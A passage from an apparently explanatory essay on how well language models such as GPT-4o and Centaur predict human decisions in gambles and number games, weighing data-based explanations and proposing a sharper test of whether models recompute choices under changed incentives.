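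Centaur provides some evidence that the error comes from the training data. After training that included gambles from the same collection, it predicted individual choices among them about as well as the best formula from psychology, even without the history. A network of this kind can therefore represent how people gamble, but ordinary text doesn't provide the right evidence, since it contains much more about how people ought to choose than about how often they choose that way. Liu and colleagues suggest two further causes. Editors remove mistakes from published writing, and the people who rate a chat model's answers may reward what they expect of others instead of what others do.

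All five models in the study date from 2024. Reasoning models write out steps by default, which might make the error worse, or they might distinguish questions about people from arithmetic problems.

### Which predictions held up

In the number game, GPT-4o's own choices were further from people's than an even spread would have been, and accuracy on gambles was mediocre. Accuracy should have held up in these unfamiliar settings if pretraining had taught language models how people decide. But GPT-4o can't be relying only on stored regularities either, because those wouldn't cover a game with an invented bonus rule, and it found plausible choices in hundreds of such games once it had a belief to reason from. Both findings fit the patchwork view. They also fit the suggestion that models have usable knowledge about people but apply it only when the text calls for it, and the evidence from the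 monkeys favours this second explanation.

Centaur's results help less in deciding between the views than one might expect from the number of choices behind them. Centaur kept its lead with new cover stories and with a third option, as a model of agents would, but those settings were close to the training data, and the participant's own record was always available. Its behavior in free play and card sorting seems more like the result of learned sequences. Together, the results on gambles and sweets support the folk-theory view better than any other evidence so far, subject to the reservation about textbooks.

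A sharper test would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers could let people play many rounds under one set of incentives and then announce a change, for instance that nobody will inspect their work any more. A model would see each person's record up to the announcement and predict only the next choice, because it could predict later ones by copying choices made after the change. The earlier record would suggest that people will keep their old habits, so only a model that recomputed each person's choice under the new incentives would predict who changes course at once.

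The folk theory supports more than one prediction in such a test. If a predictor treats people as maximisers of expected value, it will predict that the clerk at the till takes the 100 whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%, since the penalty is 400. If it has learned from people's descriptions of their own honesty, it will predict that he leaves the money there. People hold both views of one another, and the studies of gambles and number games don't show which one a language model would apply to a person alone with someone else's money.
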